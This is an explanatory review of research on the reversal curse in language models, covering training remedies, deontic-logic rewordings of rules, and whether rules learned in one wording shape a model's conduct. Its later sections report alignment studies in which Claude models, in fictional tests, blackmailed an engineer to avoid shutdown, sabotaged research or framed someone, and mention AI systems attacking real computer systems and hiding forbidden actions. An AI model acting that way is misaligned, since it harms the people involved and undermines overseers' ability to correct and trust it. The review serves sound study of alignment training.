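Ma and colleagues keep the ordinary training objective but add statements that link a person to the same person, such as "The name of Alice is Alice." They call this addition an identity bridge. The statements contain no reversed facts and no information about who is married to whom, but they change the weights the model learns.

A single pair, $a$ and $b$, shows how. Suppose that training finds the smallest weight matrix that fits the data, as in Ma and colleagues' account of the curse, and measures size by the nuclear norm. The columns stand for the inputs $a$ and $b$, the rows for the outputs $a$ and $b$, and $x$ is the reverse link from $b$ to $a$:

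$$W_{\text{forward}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&x\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad W_{\text{bridge}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&x\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix contains only the forward fact. Its norm is $1+|x|$, so the smallest version has $x=0$ and no reverse link. The second also contains the links from $a$ to $a$ and from $b$ to $b$. For $x$ between 0 and 1, its norm is

$$\sqrt{4+(1-x)^2}$$

which is about 2.24 when $x=0$ and exactly 2 when $x=1$. The smallest matrix now includes the reverse link, even though no training example asked for it. Ma and colleagues prove a general version for many pairs, in which the right answer to every reverse question scores higher than any other.

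Their experiments with a real language model required different wording. They fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 100 invented marriages. With "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse the facts. It had learned to copy the name in the question, so it often answered that Bob's wife was Bob. When they instead used "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times, accuracy on questions such as "The wife of Bob is?" rose from zero to about 50%.

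Accuracy depended on weight decay, rising from 12% at a weight decay of 0.15 to a peak of 55% at 0.30, then falling at higher values. Kim and colleagues also found that their models learned to reverse facts only with enough weight decay, which supports the idea that pressure towards small weights matters.

Seo and Lim tried identity-bridge data on an 8-billion-parameter model with real parent-child facts. The model scored 1.3%, compared with 2.0% for the same kind of model without the data. Name length may be part of the reason, since Ma and colleagues' method already did badly with three-token names, and real people's full names are often longer. So far, the identity bridge is more useful as evidence that ordinary training can produce a reverse link than as a practical remedy.

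### One fact, two entries

A remedy that works might teach the model a single fact that it can use in either direction, or it might make the model store the fact twice, once for each direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked inside models to find out which.

They compared two kinds of masked training. One was BERT's fill-in-the-blank method. The other works with an ordinary autoregressive model, in their case Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. Each example contains a copy of the sentence with some words hidden, followed by the full sentence, and the model trains only on predicting the second copy. The training data contained many of the facts in both directions. The test facts appeared in one direction only, and the researchers asked about them in reverse. The last column shows what happened when training never hid the source, the entity that a reverse question asks for:

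| Facts | BERT's method | Masked copy first | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Ordinary next-token training scored near zero on the same tests. On the two language-based sets, the methods ran on different models, so the gap in their scores may come as much from differences between BERT and Gemma as from the training.

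The zeros show that the model had to be trained to predict the source. With artificial relations, the researchers also varied which parts of the sentence they hid. The autoregressive model produced some correct reversals with every version that sometimes hid the source. BERT's method worked reliably only when training hid both the source and the target.

To see how the models stored the facts, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded hidden states just before each model answered. They measured the angle between the state for each of 20 facts and the state for its reverse. The states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and in BERT the reverse looked much like an unrelated fact.

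Two distant states could still have a regular connection. In some language models, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" gives about the same result as subtracting "woman" from "queen", and reversal might work in a similar way. To check, Coda-Forno and colleagues calculated two kinds of difference:

$$\Delta_{\text{rev}}=F_1-R_1\qquad\qquad \Delta_2=F_1-F_2$$

Here $F_1$ is the state for a fact, $R_1$ the state for its reverse, and $F_2$ the state for some other fact. They then trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to tell the two kinds of difference apart. If reversal had a consistent direction in the model's internal space, the probe should have found it. For Gemma, the probe couldn't distinguish a reversal from the difference between two unrelated facts. For BERT, it mainly confused reversals with differences between facts about the same source.

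Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both methods store the forward and reverse directions as separate entries, but they acknowledge that a linear probe can't rule out a nonlinear connection. The distances have a more basic problem, which is that a model about to say "Bob" should be in a different state from one about to say "Alice", even if both answers come from the same stored fact. This test would probably also miss the structure that Kim and colleagues found, because that structure links the vectors for two people through a matrix and doesn't require a fixed difference between a fact and its reverse. Kitouni and colleagues saw a regular pattern in a two-dimensional plot of entities after variable masking, but they judged it by eye and used a much simpler task.

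Still, one would expect two entries from this kind of training. This is consistent with Jeon and colleagues' theory, in which forward training and reverse questions use the same weight, because that weight leads from Bob to Alice in both cases. Getting from Alice to Bob uses another weight, $Y_{B,A}$, which the model learns when training hides Bob. Masked training can therefore teach two separate links from one sentence. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* applies the same idea to editing by installing the new fact separately from each side of the statement.

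### Solving the problem or avoiding it

Critics of these remedies say that training a model in the reverse direction doesn't overcome the reversal curse. Lv and colleagues argue that adding reversed data encourages a model to memorize the reversed facts without improving its reasoning. The 2026 paper *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* treats the reversal curse as one case of a wider failure to work out the consequences of facts, and describes the training remedies as specialized.

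Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues defend their method by pointing to what the psychologist Tania Lombrozo calls "learning by thinking", in which a person learns something new by thinking about what they already know. The reverse fact is implicit in the training sentence, and writing it down makes it available later, when the sentence is no longer in the prompt. On this view, the model does the reasoning itself, but before the question is asked instead of after. Kitouni and colleagues argue instead that if the curse comes from learning only one order of prediction, then learning the others fixes the cause.

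The two sides are partly arguing about different goals. Training on a given set of facts in both directions clearly helps a model answer reverse questions about those facts, but there is much less evidence that it teaches the model to reverse new ones. Coda-Forno and colleagues' models trained on thousands of artificial facts in both directions, yet scored 0% on new facts unless they practised predicting the source. Golovneva and colleagues found that reverse pretraining gave no advantage over an equal amount of ordinary pretraining when models later learned about invented celebrities, with reversed text included in fine-tuning for both.

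Masked training is harder to classify. The same procedure works for any sentence without anyone writing out the reverse fact, so Lv and colleagues have some reason to prefer it to adding reversed data. But the model is still trained to predict Alice from Bob for each fact. In the version Coda-Forno and colleagues used with Gemma, the masked copy even puts Bob's name before Alice's in the training text.

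The identity bridge comes closer to teaching reversal, because no training example leads from Bob's name to Alice's. But the sentence "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" gives the model practice in producing Alice's name, and writing that sentence requires someone who knows that "wife" is the inverse of "husband". Kim and colleagues' models needed no such help, but they learned from artificial families with complete and regular sets of relations. Apart from these cases, there is little evidence that applying a remedy to some facts teaches a model to reverse others.

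This may not matter much to a company that wants a model to know the company's documents, because the company can generate the reversed statements before fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues' method makes that fairly easy. But their prompt for single sentences asks for reversals and gives examples of them, so someone had already noticed that reversals were missing. A model trained this way may still fail on any kind of inference that nobody thought to include.

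## Which rewordings of a rule should carry over?

A model that doesn't carry a rule over from one wording to another has made a mistake only if both wordings mean the same thing. This is easy to check for most of the facts discussed so far. If Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time", then the director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington. Rules can be reversed in more ways than these facts can, and some of those reversals produce a different rule.

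The table takes the rule "If an auditor asks, you must attach the log" and rewords it in eight ways.

| Change | New wording | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Action first | You must attach the log if an auditor asks. | Yes |
| Prohibition of the opposite | If an auditor asks, you must not leave out the log. | Yes |
| Absence of permission | If an auditor asks, you have no permission to leave out the log. | Yes |
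| Duty to claim | An auditor who asks has a claim that you attach the log. | Yes, if you owe the duty to the auditor |
| Obligation to permission | If an auditor asks, you may attach the log. | Yes, if your duties don't conflict |
| Converse | If you must attach the log, an auditor has asked. | No |
| Swapped roles | If you ask, an auditor must attach the log. | No |
| Permission to obligation | You may attach the log, so you must. | No |

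The first four wordings are equivalent to the original, given the condition in the fourth row. The fifth is weaker, so it follows from the original but does not imply it.

### Rewordings that keep the meaning

Putting the action first is the closest match to reversing a fact, because it changes only the order of the two linked items. Adding the word "only", however, changes the rule's meaning. "Attach the log only if an auditor asks" forbids attaching the log in all other cases, which the original rule doesn't do.

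The next two rewordings come from deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the traditional scheme, which usually starts from obligation and defines the other notions in terms of it. If $Op$ means that $p$ is obligatory and $\neg$ means "not", then

$$\text{forbidden: } Fp = O\neg p \qquad\qquad \text{permitted: } Pp=\neg O\neg p$$

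An act $p$ is forbidden ($Fp$) if there is an obligation not to do it ($O\neg p$), and permitted if there is no such obligation. Replacing $p$ with $\neg p$ in the first definition gives $F\neg p = O\neg\neg p = Op$, so a duty to attach the log is the same as a prohibition on not attaching it.

The definition of permission is more open to dispute. *Multiagent Games with Permissive Norms* (Hansen and van der Torre, 2008) explains that Georg Henrik von Wright, who founded modern deontic logic in 1951, soon decided that there was more than one kind. An act has weak permission if nothing forbids it. It has strong permission only if some norm also covers it. Suppose a company's rules never mention sending logs to a supplier. An employee then has weak permission to send them, but nobody at the company has authorized it. A model should therefore treat "not forbidden" and "permitted" as equivalent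 only in the weak sense, and should not conclude from a gap in the rules that someone approved the act.

The fourth rewording restates a rule from the other party's side. It comes from Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist of the early twentieth century who separated several things that lawyers call "rights". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), his central definition is that A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. So an employer's duty to pay an employee her wages is the same arrangement as the employee's claim to be paid. "Has a claim against" is the inverse relation of "has a duty to", just as "has as child" is the inverse of "has as mother". A model that learned only about employers' duties and couldn't say what employees have a claim to would show something very like the reversal curse.

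A duty gives someone a claim only if it is a duty to that person. An employee who must attach the log for auditors may owe that duty to the employer, in which case the auditor has no claim to the log. Other kinds of right have different counterparts. Someone who finds a shell on a beach has what Hohfeld called a privilege to pick it up, meaning they have no duty to leave it there. The counterpart is that other people have no claim that the finder leave it. It doesn't follow that they have a duty to let the finder take it, and one of them may pick it up first. *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) connects the two schemes by describing a privilege as a weak permission that holds towards a particular person.

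### Rewordings that change the rule

The converse fails because a rule can give one reason for an action without ruling out others. The company might also require the log after every system failure, so an employee who must attach it can't conclude that an auditor has asked. The same mistake is often worded as "If no auditor asks, you don't have to attach the log", and a model that followed this rule would leave the log out after a failure.

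One valid reversal of the conditional is the contrapositive, which swaps the two halves and negates both. If you are not required to attach the log, then no auditor has asked. This applies to the duty, not to what people do. If the log is missing, it may be that no auditor asked, or that one did and an employee broke the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the general point that an obligatory act may not happen, whereas whatever is necessarily true is true.

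It is easy to mistake swapped roles for a correct rewording. From "The employer must pay the employee", a model might produce "The employee has a claim to payment from the employer" or "The employee must pay the employer". Both put the employee first, but only the first also changes "must pay" to "has a claim to payment from", which keeps the duty on the employer. The second makes the same error as "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's mother is Tom Cruise", but a misassigned duty is harder to notice than an absurd family tie.

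Permission and obligation are linked in one direction only. In symbols, the step from obligation to permission is

$$Op\rightarrow Pp \qquad\text{or, by the definition above,}\qquad Op\rightarrow\neg O\neg p$$

The second version states that nobody is required both to do something and not to do it. Standard deontic logic assumes this, but real rulebooks sometimes contain conflicting duties. If one policy requires an employee to attach the log and another forbids sharing it, the employee must attach it but, by the definition, has no permission to. The reverse inference, from permission to obligation, fails even when the rules are consistent, since a worker who may take a holiday in June doesn't have to take one.

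A model that reversed everything it learned would therefore be wrong about rules much more often than about names and descriptions. For example, a model might link auditors and logs equally strongly in both directions and use the link regardless of wording. Asked when it must attach the log, it would correctly answer that it must do so when an auditor asks. Shown a report with a log attached, it would also conclude that an auditor had asked for it, which the rule doesn't imply. This model would get full marks on a test of only valid rewordings and seem to have overcome the reversal curse. A model with no reverse link might do well on a test of only false converses, because it would have no link from logs to auditors. A useful test needs both kinds of item, scored separately.

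### Should anyone expect sentences to reverse?

Calling the reversal curse an error is also open to a broader objection. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg, 2025) argues that researchers too often judge language models by the standards of formal logic, which natural language doesn't follow. According to the paper, speakers combine a huge number of learned patterns, each with its own restrictions on what can fill it. "Orange is the new black" follows one such pattern. Translated into logic, it would presumably be equivalent to "Black is the old orange", which doesn't convey the same thing.

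They apply this to the reversal curse. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" differs in meaning from "A physical illness is the same as a mental illness." Order matters even in pairs joined by "and". "Night and day" suggests a sharp contrast, while "day and night" suggests something that never stops. Training on sentences like these gives a model little basis for treating what is true in one order as true in the other.

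This is a good reason not to expect models to reverse sentences in general, but a weaker defence of their failure on the invented celebrities. Berglund and colleagues meant each description to fit exactly one person, so "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" states an identity, and identity is symmetric. Reversing the sentence may change its emphasis but not who composed the piece. Weissweiler and colleagues come close to granting this when they say it is perhaps reasonable to expect truly symmetric knowledge to be reversible. Their account also doesn't explain why the same models reverse these sentences almost perfectly when they appear in the prompt. If models had learned from ordinary language to avoid reversing sentences, we would expect to see some sign of it there too.

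The objection has more force for rules, because people often mean more by a conditional than its logical content. A parent who says "If you finish your homework, you can watch television" usually also means "and not otherwise." A child who infers the converse has understood the parent correctly, and a model that rejects it on logical grounds arguably has not. Anyone testing models on converses should choose rules that don't invite this reading or state that other conditions may also apply.

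### Do models make these inferences in context?

If a model can't make an inference even when the rule is in the prompt, training may not be to blame for its failure. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can make such inferences, using 640 problems about single statements of obligation or permission. In each problem, the model has to decide whether a hypothesis, such as "You are permitted not to attend the meeting", follows from a premise, such as "You are not required to attend the meeting". Some problems agree with common sense, some contradict it, and others use made-up words such as "flibbertigibbet".

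They tested five models. These are some of the results for GPT-4o, the best overall, in percent correct:

| Inference | Question only | With worked examples | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not required, so may refrain | 96.67 | 96.67 | 96.67 |
| May refrain, so not required | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Not permitted, so must refrain | 71.67 | 90 | 31.67 |
| Required, so permitted | 56.67 | 81.67 | 78.33 |
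| Not permitted, so not required | 100 | 100 | 78.33 |
| Permitted, so required (invalid) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4o never mistook a permission for an obligation. It mostly erred by rejecting valid conclusions, and it did so inconsistently. "Required, so permitted" and "not permitted, so not required" are contrapositives, so anyone who accepts one should accept the other. When the prompt contained only the question, the model accepted the second every time but the first little more than half the time.

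Ozeki and colleagues attribute some of the errors to wording. GPT-4o answered that "You can choose to take care of your health" does not follow from "You must take care of your health", because it interpreted "can choose to" as meaning that taking care was optional. Many people would read the phrase the same way, so this item arguably tests the benchmark's phrasing more than the model's logic. But "can choose to" is only one of five ways the benchmark expresses permission, so if the five appear about equally often, that wording can't account for most of the errors.

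The step from "not permitted" to "must refrain" is a true equivalence in the traditional scheme, so errors on it are harder to defend. When given only the question, GPT-4o got all 20 of the common-sense problems right, but only 9 of the 20 that contradicted common sense. It could evidently make the inference but often failed to apply it to such content, a bias that people show too. Asking for written reasoning made this inference much less reliable, and Ozeki and colleagues report that the reasoning often introduced a wrong intermediate step that led to a wrong answer.

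The same benchmark has 480 problems that combine a general rule with a particular case. These include the converse fallacy, which is inferring "A is B" from "if A is B, A must C" and "A must C". For every model, the detailed scores for this fallacy are identical to those for a different one, which looks like a printing error, so they are poor evidence of how often models accept a false converse.

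A better source on that question is the Wason selection task, a puzzle psychologists have used since the 1960s. Take the rule "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves" and four cards, each with a situation on one side and what the nurse did on the other. The visible sides read "blood", "no blood", "gloves" and "no gloves". To check whether anyone broke the rule, one must turn over "blood" and "no gloves". The "gloves" card is tempting but irrelevant, since nurses may wear gloves for other reasons. It would matter only if the converse were also a rule. To see that the "no gloves" card matters, one has to reason from the action back to the condition. In the original version, which uses arbitrary rules about letters and numbers, fewer than one person in ten chooses the right two cards.

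Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 160 such problems to nine open-weight models. Half had deontic rules like the one about gloves, and half had descriptive rules, such as one that puts a musical instrument on the back of every card with a multiple of 3. An answer counted only if the model chose exactly the right cards. These are the scores with no worked examples, in percent, for six of the models:

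| Model | Deontic rules | Descriptive rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100 | 70 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 98.8 | 60 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 97.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5 | 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5 | 12.5 |

Picking two cards at random would give the right pair about 17% of the time, so the smallest model was roughly guessing. The three highest-scoring models were trained to reason before they answer, and they almost never got a deontic rule wrong. So good models can tell a rule this short from its converse when the rule is in the prompt.

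All nine models did better on deontic rules than on descriptive ones, as people do, but the word "must" is not clearly the reason. The descriptive rules pair unrelated things, while the deontic ones mostly describe recognizable situations, so the models may have done better because the content was more familiar.

Given the rule "If it is sunny, then the guard is obliged to unlock the door", gpt-oss-20b, one of the weaker models, chose to check the guard who was unlocking the door instead of the one who was leaving. Across all the rules that required an action, it chose the card showing a failure to act only 47.5% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the card showing the forbidden act when a rule prohibited an action. Abe and colleagues attribute such errors to matching bias, a tendency to pick whatever the rule mentions and overlook a "not". If they are right, some models could apply a rule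 differently when it is worded as a duty than when it is worded as a prohibition of the opposite, even with the rule in the prompt.

Abe and colleagues left out rules that grant permission because, unlike obligations, such rules cannot be broken. A visitor doesn't break the rule "If the lamp is on, then the visitor is allowed to enter the room" by staying outside or by entering when the lamp is off, so turning over a card could not reveal a violation.

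A test of rewording should keep its rules short, because models can misapply longer rules even when they are in the prompt. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks in which models apply real rules, including US immigration and housing law, to particular cases. On the hardest parts, the best scores were 44.4% on a set of numerical problems and 46.6 out of 100 on a set about housing. These tasks require models to find the relevant provisions and combine them correctly, so they don't measure whether a model recognizes a reworded rule.

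### An illustrative test

The following design is an illustration, not a report of an experiment. Suppose that researchers fine-tune a model on the rule "If an auditor asks, attach the log", in many paraphrases that all keep the condition first. They then test it in five ways:

| Test | Prompt | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Same order | If an auditor asks, you must | attach the log |
| Action first | You must attach the log if | an auditor asks |
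| Conduct | An auditor's request for a report | A report with the log attached |
| Question | When must you attach the log? | When an auditor asks |
| False converse | Someone had to attach the log. Does it follow that an auditor asked? | No |

The conduct test belongs with the same-order test, because the auditor's request comes first and the model has to supply the action. If rules behave like the facts about invented celebrities, the model should do well on both. It should fail the action-first test and the question, which both mention the log and require the model to name the auditor. A model that passed the same-order test but failed the conduct test would have a different problem, because it could state the rule but would not follow it.

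Every test also needs an in-context control, in which the original model, before fine-tuning, is given the rule in its prompt. If that model can't correctly answer when it must attach the log, the question is badly worded or too hard, and the fine-tuned model's failure isn't evidence about training. The original model should also take the tests without the rule, because it may already associate auditors with logs, and it may reject the false converse just because it tends to answer "no". For the same reason, the researchers would need many rules, not just the one about auditors, and these should pair conditions with actions arbitrarily so that a model could learn the pairings only from fine-tuning.

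Each action in those rules should appear with only one condition, so that the question has a single right answer. But if the model has only seen the log attached for auditors, it can sensibly guess that an auditor asked, even though the rule doesn't imply it. The false-converse test therefore has the model judge whether the conclusion follows from the rule, not whether it is likely. Adding a few rules that give the same action under two conditions would make the distinction clearer, provided that the researchers leave those extra rules out when scoring the question.

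The experiments on facts suggest two more precautions. First, the training should include questions about other rules, because a model trained only on statements may fail a question for lack of practice in answering them, as happened with Jang and colleagues' capitals. Second, half of the rules should put the action first in training, as one set did in Berglund and colleagues' experiment with instructions. If direction is the problem, the model should show the opposite pattern on these rules. It would be able to say when to attach the log, but would leave it out when an auditor asked.

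## Does a rule taught in one wording govern conduct under another?

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues ran an experiment much like the one about auditors and logs, except that each rule told the model how to answer one particular question. They made pairs of questions and answers and wrote them as instructions in two ways:

| Order | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Question first | Answer "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web". |
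| Answer first | Answer with "Charlotte's Web" when you see "What was your favorite book as a child?" |

The answer-first version puts the action before the condition, which doesn't change the meaning.

They trained separate Llama-1 models on the two kinds of instruction, with 1,100 pairs in each dataset. For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included a worked example, with the question followed by its answer. They tested the models on the other 100, which appeared only as instructions, by giving them the question in the same layout as the examples. Models of all three sizes, from 7 to 30 billion parameters, gave the prescribed answer more than 80% of the time if their instructions had put the question first, but less than 7% of the time if the answer had come first.

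Even 7% probably overstates what those models learned. Repeating trained answers at random would score lower, but a model can beat that score by guessing, because the answers are related in meaning to the questions. A model that has seen many book titles can answer a question about books with one of them and will sometimes be right. Training another model without the 100 held-out instructions would show how much of the score comes from such guesses.

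The two conditions differed only in order and in the training settings, which the researchers tuned for each dataset, so order almost certainly caused the gap. The models had 1,000 worked examples of how the instructions relate to replies, which is far more help than in the celebrity experiment, where only thirty facts appeared in both orders. Jang and colleagues' models failed to name capitals because the form of the request was unfamiliar. That isn't the problem here, because the worked examples also gave the models practice in the test's format.

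A model could get these high scores without treating the sentence as an instruction. In a question-first instruction, only the word "with" separates the question from the answer, so the model could simply be continuing a familiar string of words.

This is weak evidence about values. "Charlotte's Web" is the right reply only because of the instruction. A norm like "don't deceive people" appears in pretraining text in many wordings, presumably in both orders, along with stories about people who kept it or broke it. Each of these instructions also covers one exact question, while such a norm applies even to situations nobody has written down. The models were small by current standards and had not previously been trained to follow instructions.

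Berglund and colleagues leave other relations, including logical implication, to future work. Their example pairs "X implies Y" with "Not X implies not Y", but the second doesn't follow from the first, so a test based on this pair could mark a model wrong for correctly rejecting the inference.

### Describing a chatbot and behaving like one

Most rules cover more than one exact question. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) tested these broader instructions. Two members of the team discovered the reversal curse while working on this project. The team invented seven chatbots, each with its own habit. For example, Pangolin answers in German, and Aardvark replies to the name of a country with its international calling code. The fine-tuning data described these habits but contained no examples of them. The test prompt named a chatbot and asked a question, and the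 model had to reply as that chatbot would, without writing its reasoning first.

The largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6% when the fine-tuning data repeated a single description of each chatbot 300 times. The original model, with no fine-tuning, scored 2%, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in how they graded one of the seven tasks. Replacing the copies with 300 paraphrases raised the score to 17%. Worked examples from other chatbots, which might have taught the model that descriptions predict behaviour, didn't help without paraphrases. When the data contained both paraphrases and worked examples, larger models did better than smaller ones.

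A score of 17% is still low, but it is an average over seven very different tasks. In one of the paper's illustrations, the model answers correctly as Pangolin but fails as Aardvark. Some failures may also be unrelated to the description, since a model that knows what Aardvark does may not know the calling code for Zimbabwe.

Order can't explain why the repeated descriptions failed. "The Pangolin chatbot responds in German to all questions" puts the chatbot's name before its behaviour, and the test also gave the name and left the model to supply the behaviour. But the model had to go from a statement about German to writing in German, and a further test supports the idea that this step was the difficulty. With enough training data, even the smallest models learned to recall what a chatbot does when the researchers asked in a new way, but they improved much less at behaving that way themselves.

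It's unclear why paraphrases help. They may work partly by changing the order of name and habit, since one of them, "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", puts the habit first. In the online discussion of the reversal curse, a member of the team wrote that the method needed at least ten paraphrases of every fact and that these probably varied the order of keywords, but doubted that order alone was enough. A test could use 300 paraphrases that all put the chatbot's name first. If the score stayed at 17%, variety of wording would explain the gain.

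A description that barely changes a model's behaviour may still affect what it learns later. In another experiment from the same study, a small Llama-1 model wrote film reviews in the role of Pangolin. The researchers rewarded it for a positive tone and gave up to ten times as many points for writing in German, which the prompt never mentioned. A model previously trained on descriptions of Pangolin wrote 88% of its reviews in German after 500 training steps, while a model without those descriptions never found the larger reward. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a similar effect with invented chatbots. Models first trained on statements about the chatbots and their habits were easier to train to behave like one of them, Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels.

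Rewards can also override the original descriptions. The statement that Pangolin speaks German had led the model to reply in German as Pangolin, but after the film-review training it tended to reply in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

### Order and breadth

A rule can fail to affect a model's conduct in at least two ways. In a failure of order, the model would have followed the rule if training had presented the condition and the action the other way round. In a failure of breadth, what the model learned in some situations, formats or tasks doesn't carry over to others, even though the order stays the same. For example, a model may learn to attach the log when an auditor asks for it in a conversation, but leave it out when the same request arrives while it is working with a company's software.

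Rewording a rule often changes both the order of its parts and how broadly the model must generalize, so a test of order has to keep everything else fixed. The "Charlotte's Web" experiment comes close to doing this, and it finds that the model fails to generalize when the order changes. The chatbot experiment instead finds a failure to generalize between describing a habit and having it, which is a failure of breadth.

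Training on example conversations largely avoids the order problem, because the request comes before the reply both in training and in use. Order should therefore matter most when a model learns a rule from written statements, such as a company's policies. Breadth matters for both kinds of training, and most studies of alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, examine it.

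### Learning from advice, principles and stories

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways of improving the conduct of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In fictional test scenarios, earlier versions had sometimes done things like blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three scenarios, which gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

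| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The summary of the study gives the last figure as zero, but other numbers in it imply about 1%.

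Training on scenarios that closely resembled the tests helped little at first, even though the model resisted temptation in every example. To get replies with more reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model that wrote them extra instructions, such as to be honest and respect established rules, then deleted those instructions before training. In the new examples, the model still resisted temptation but more often discussed why.

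The advice data was much less like the tests. In these conversations, a person can achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model advises them on what to do. In the tests, the model itself has the opportunity to misbehave using software tools. The advice data still worked as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios, with about 1/28 as much text.

A model can score well on these tests just by learning how to act in that kind of scenario, so Kutasov and colleagues also used an automated audit for a wider range of misconduct. Training on test-like scenarios didn't reduce misconduct in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. The company's released models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In situations far from its training,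 however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on test-like scenarios.

The benefit of training on advice seems to depend on what the advice says, not just on putting the model in the role of adviser. As the last step in preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each reply to match the relevant part of its constitution, a document in which Anthropic explains how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training.

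The researchers also taught a model the constitution more directly, by training it on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, and the constitution doesn't mention these tests. Training on a large set of this material, followed by ordinary conversations, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments with a smaller model, the benefit lasted through further training with rewards.

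Models that were better at recalling the constitution also tended to behave better in the blackmail test. This suggests that they did more than memorize it, unlike the small models, which learned to recite chatbot descriptions without acting on them. But later training with rewards made models better at recalling the constitution without improving their answers to open-ended questions about values.

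Kutasov and colleagues also turned the same documents into conversations in which a person asks a question and the model answers with the document's content. Models learned the facts less well from these conversations than from the documents. The researchers' explanation is that models get most of their knowledge from documents in pretraining and learn how to use it from conversations.

These are good results on breadth, at least for Claude and the misconduct that the tests and the audit cover, but they provide no evidence about order. In both the advice data and the tests, the dilemma comes before the model's response. The documents and stories probably express many of the same principles in both orders, but the researchers didn't test the effect of each order separately.

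### How narrow is alignment training?

Seven months later, another team at Anthropic was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The assessment is worth taking seriously because Lindsey's team studies what happens inside models and helps investigate misconduct, including cases where Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. But people who investigate failures see few of the cases where training worked, and Lindsey's judgement does not come from a controlled comparison.

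It is also compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who attribute Claude's earlier misbehaviour to training that was too narrow. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of the alignment data was conversations in which the model had no tools. This had been enough for a chatbot but not for a model that acts on its own. In one experiment, the researchers added descriptions of tools to some of the training conversations and varied the background instructions. The model never needed the tools, but its conduct in the tests improved faster. Apparently, small differences between training and use can limit how much of the training carries over.

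OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, found that stories about good behaviour had little effect. Tomek Korbak and colleagues trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose a good action, and another copy on documents about AIs that choose a bad one. A third copy received neither set. They then trained all three to solve problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, with no separate safety training.

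On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, and the one that had read about good behaviour gave the best answers. The difference mostly disappeared in conversations. On one conversational test of concern for human well-being, the copy that had read about bad behaviour did better than the one that had read about good behaviour. When the three copies acted as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

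This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's results, because the two companies trained their models differently. OpenAI used one existing collection of scenarios about fictional AIs, while Anthropic also included documents about Claude and the principles behind its conduct, and the later training differed too. The studies agree on a blackmail scenario, the one test that is nearly the same in both, where OpenAI's copy with the good examples did better. A company that tested only for blackmail might therefore overestimate how broadly the training worked.

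*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence. In the study, AI agents searched for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misconduct, including deception and flattery, without making the model much less capable. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used in their search, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. So the effects of training need not be narrow, at least within a kind of misconduct that researchers already know how to measure. The agents worked on one kind at a time, so the results are weaker evidence that better conduct in one area will carry over to another.

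OpenAI's study, Chen and colleagues' study, and Lindsey's assessment also concern breadth. None of them compares the same rule stated in two orders.

### Separate copies of one value

Results may be narrow because models don't store a value in a single place. In the online discussion of the paper by Berglund and colleagues, a commenter doubted that a model has one general idea of human happiness. It might instead have separate mechanisms for text with a cheerful tone, descriptions of a happy person, and actions that would make someone happy. Training could then change one without changing the others, even though people would see the same value in all three.

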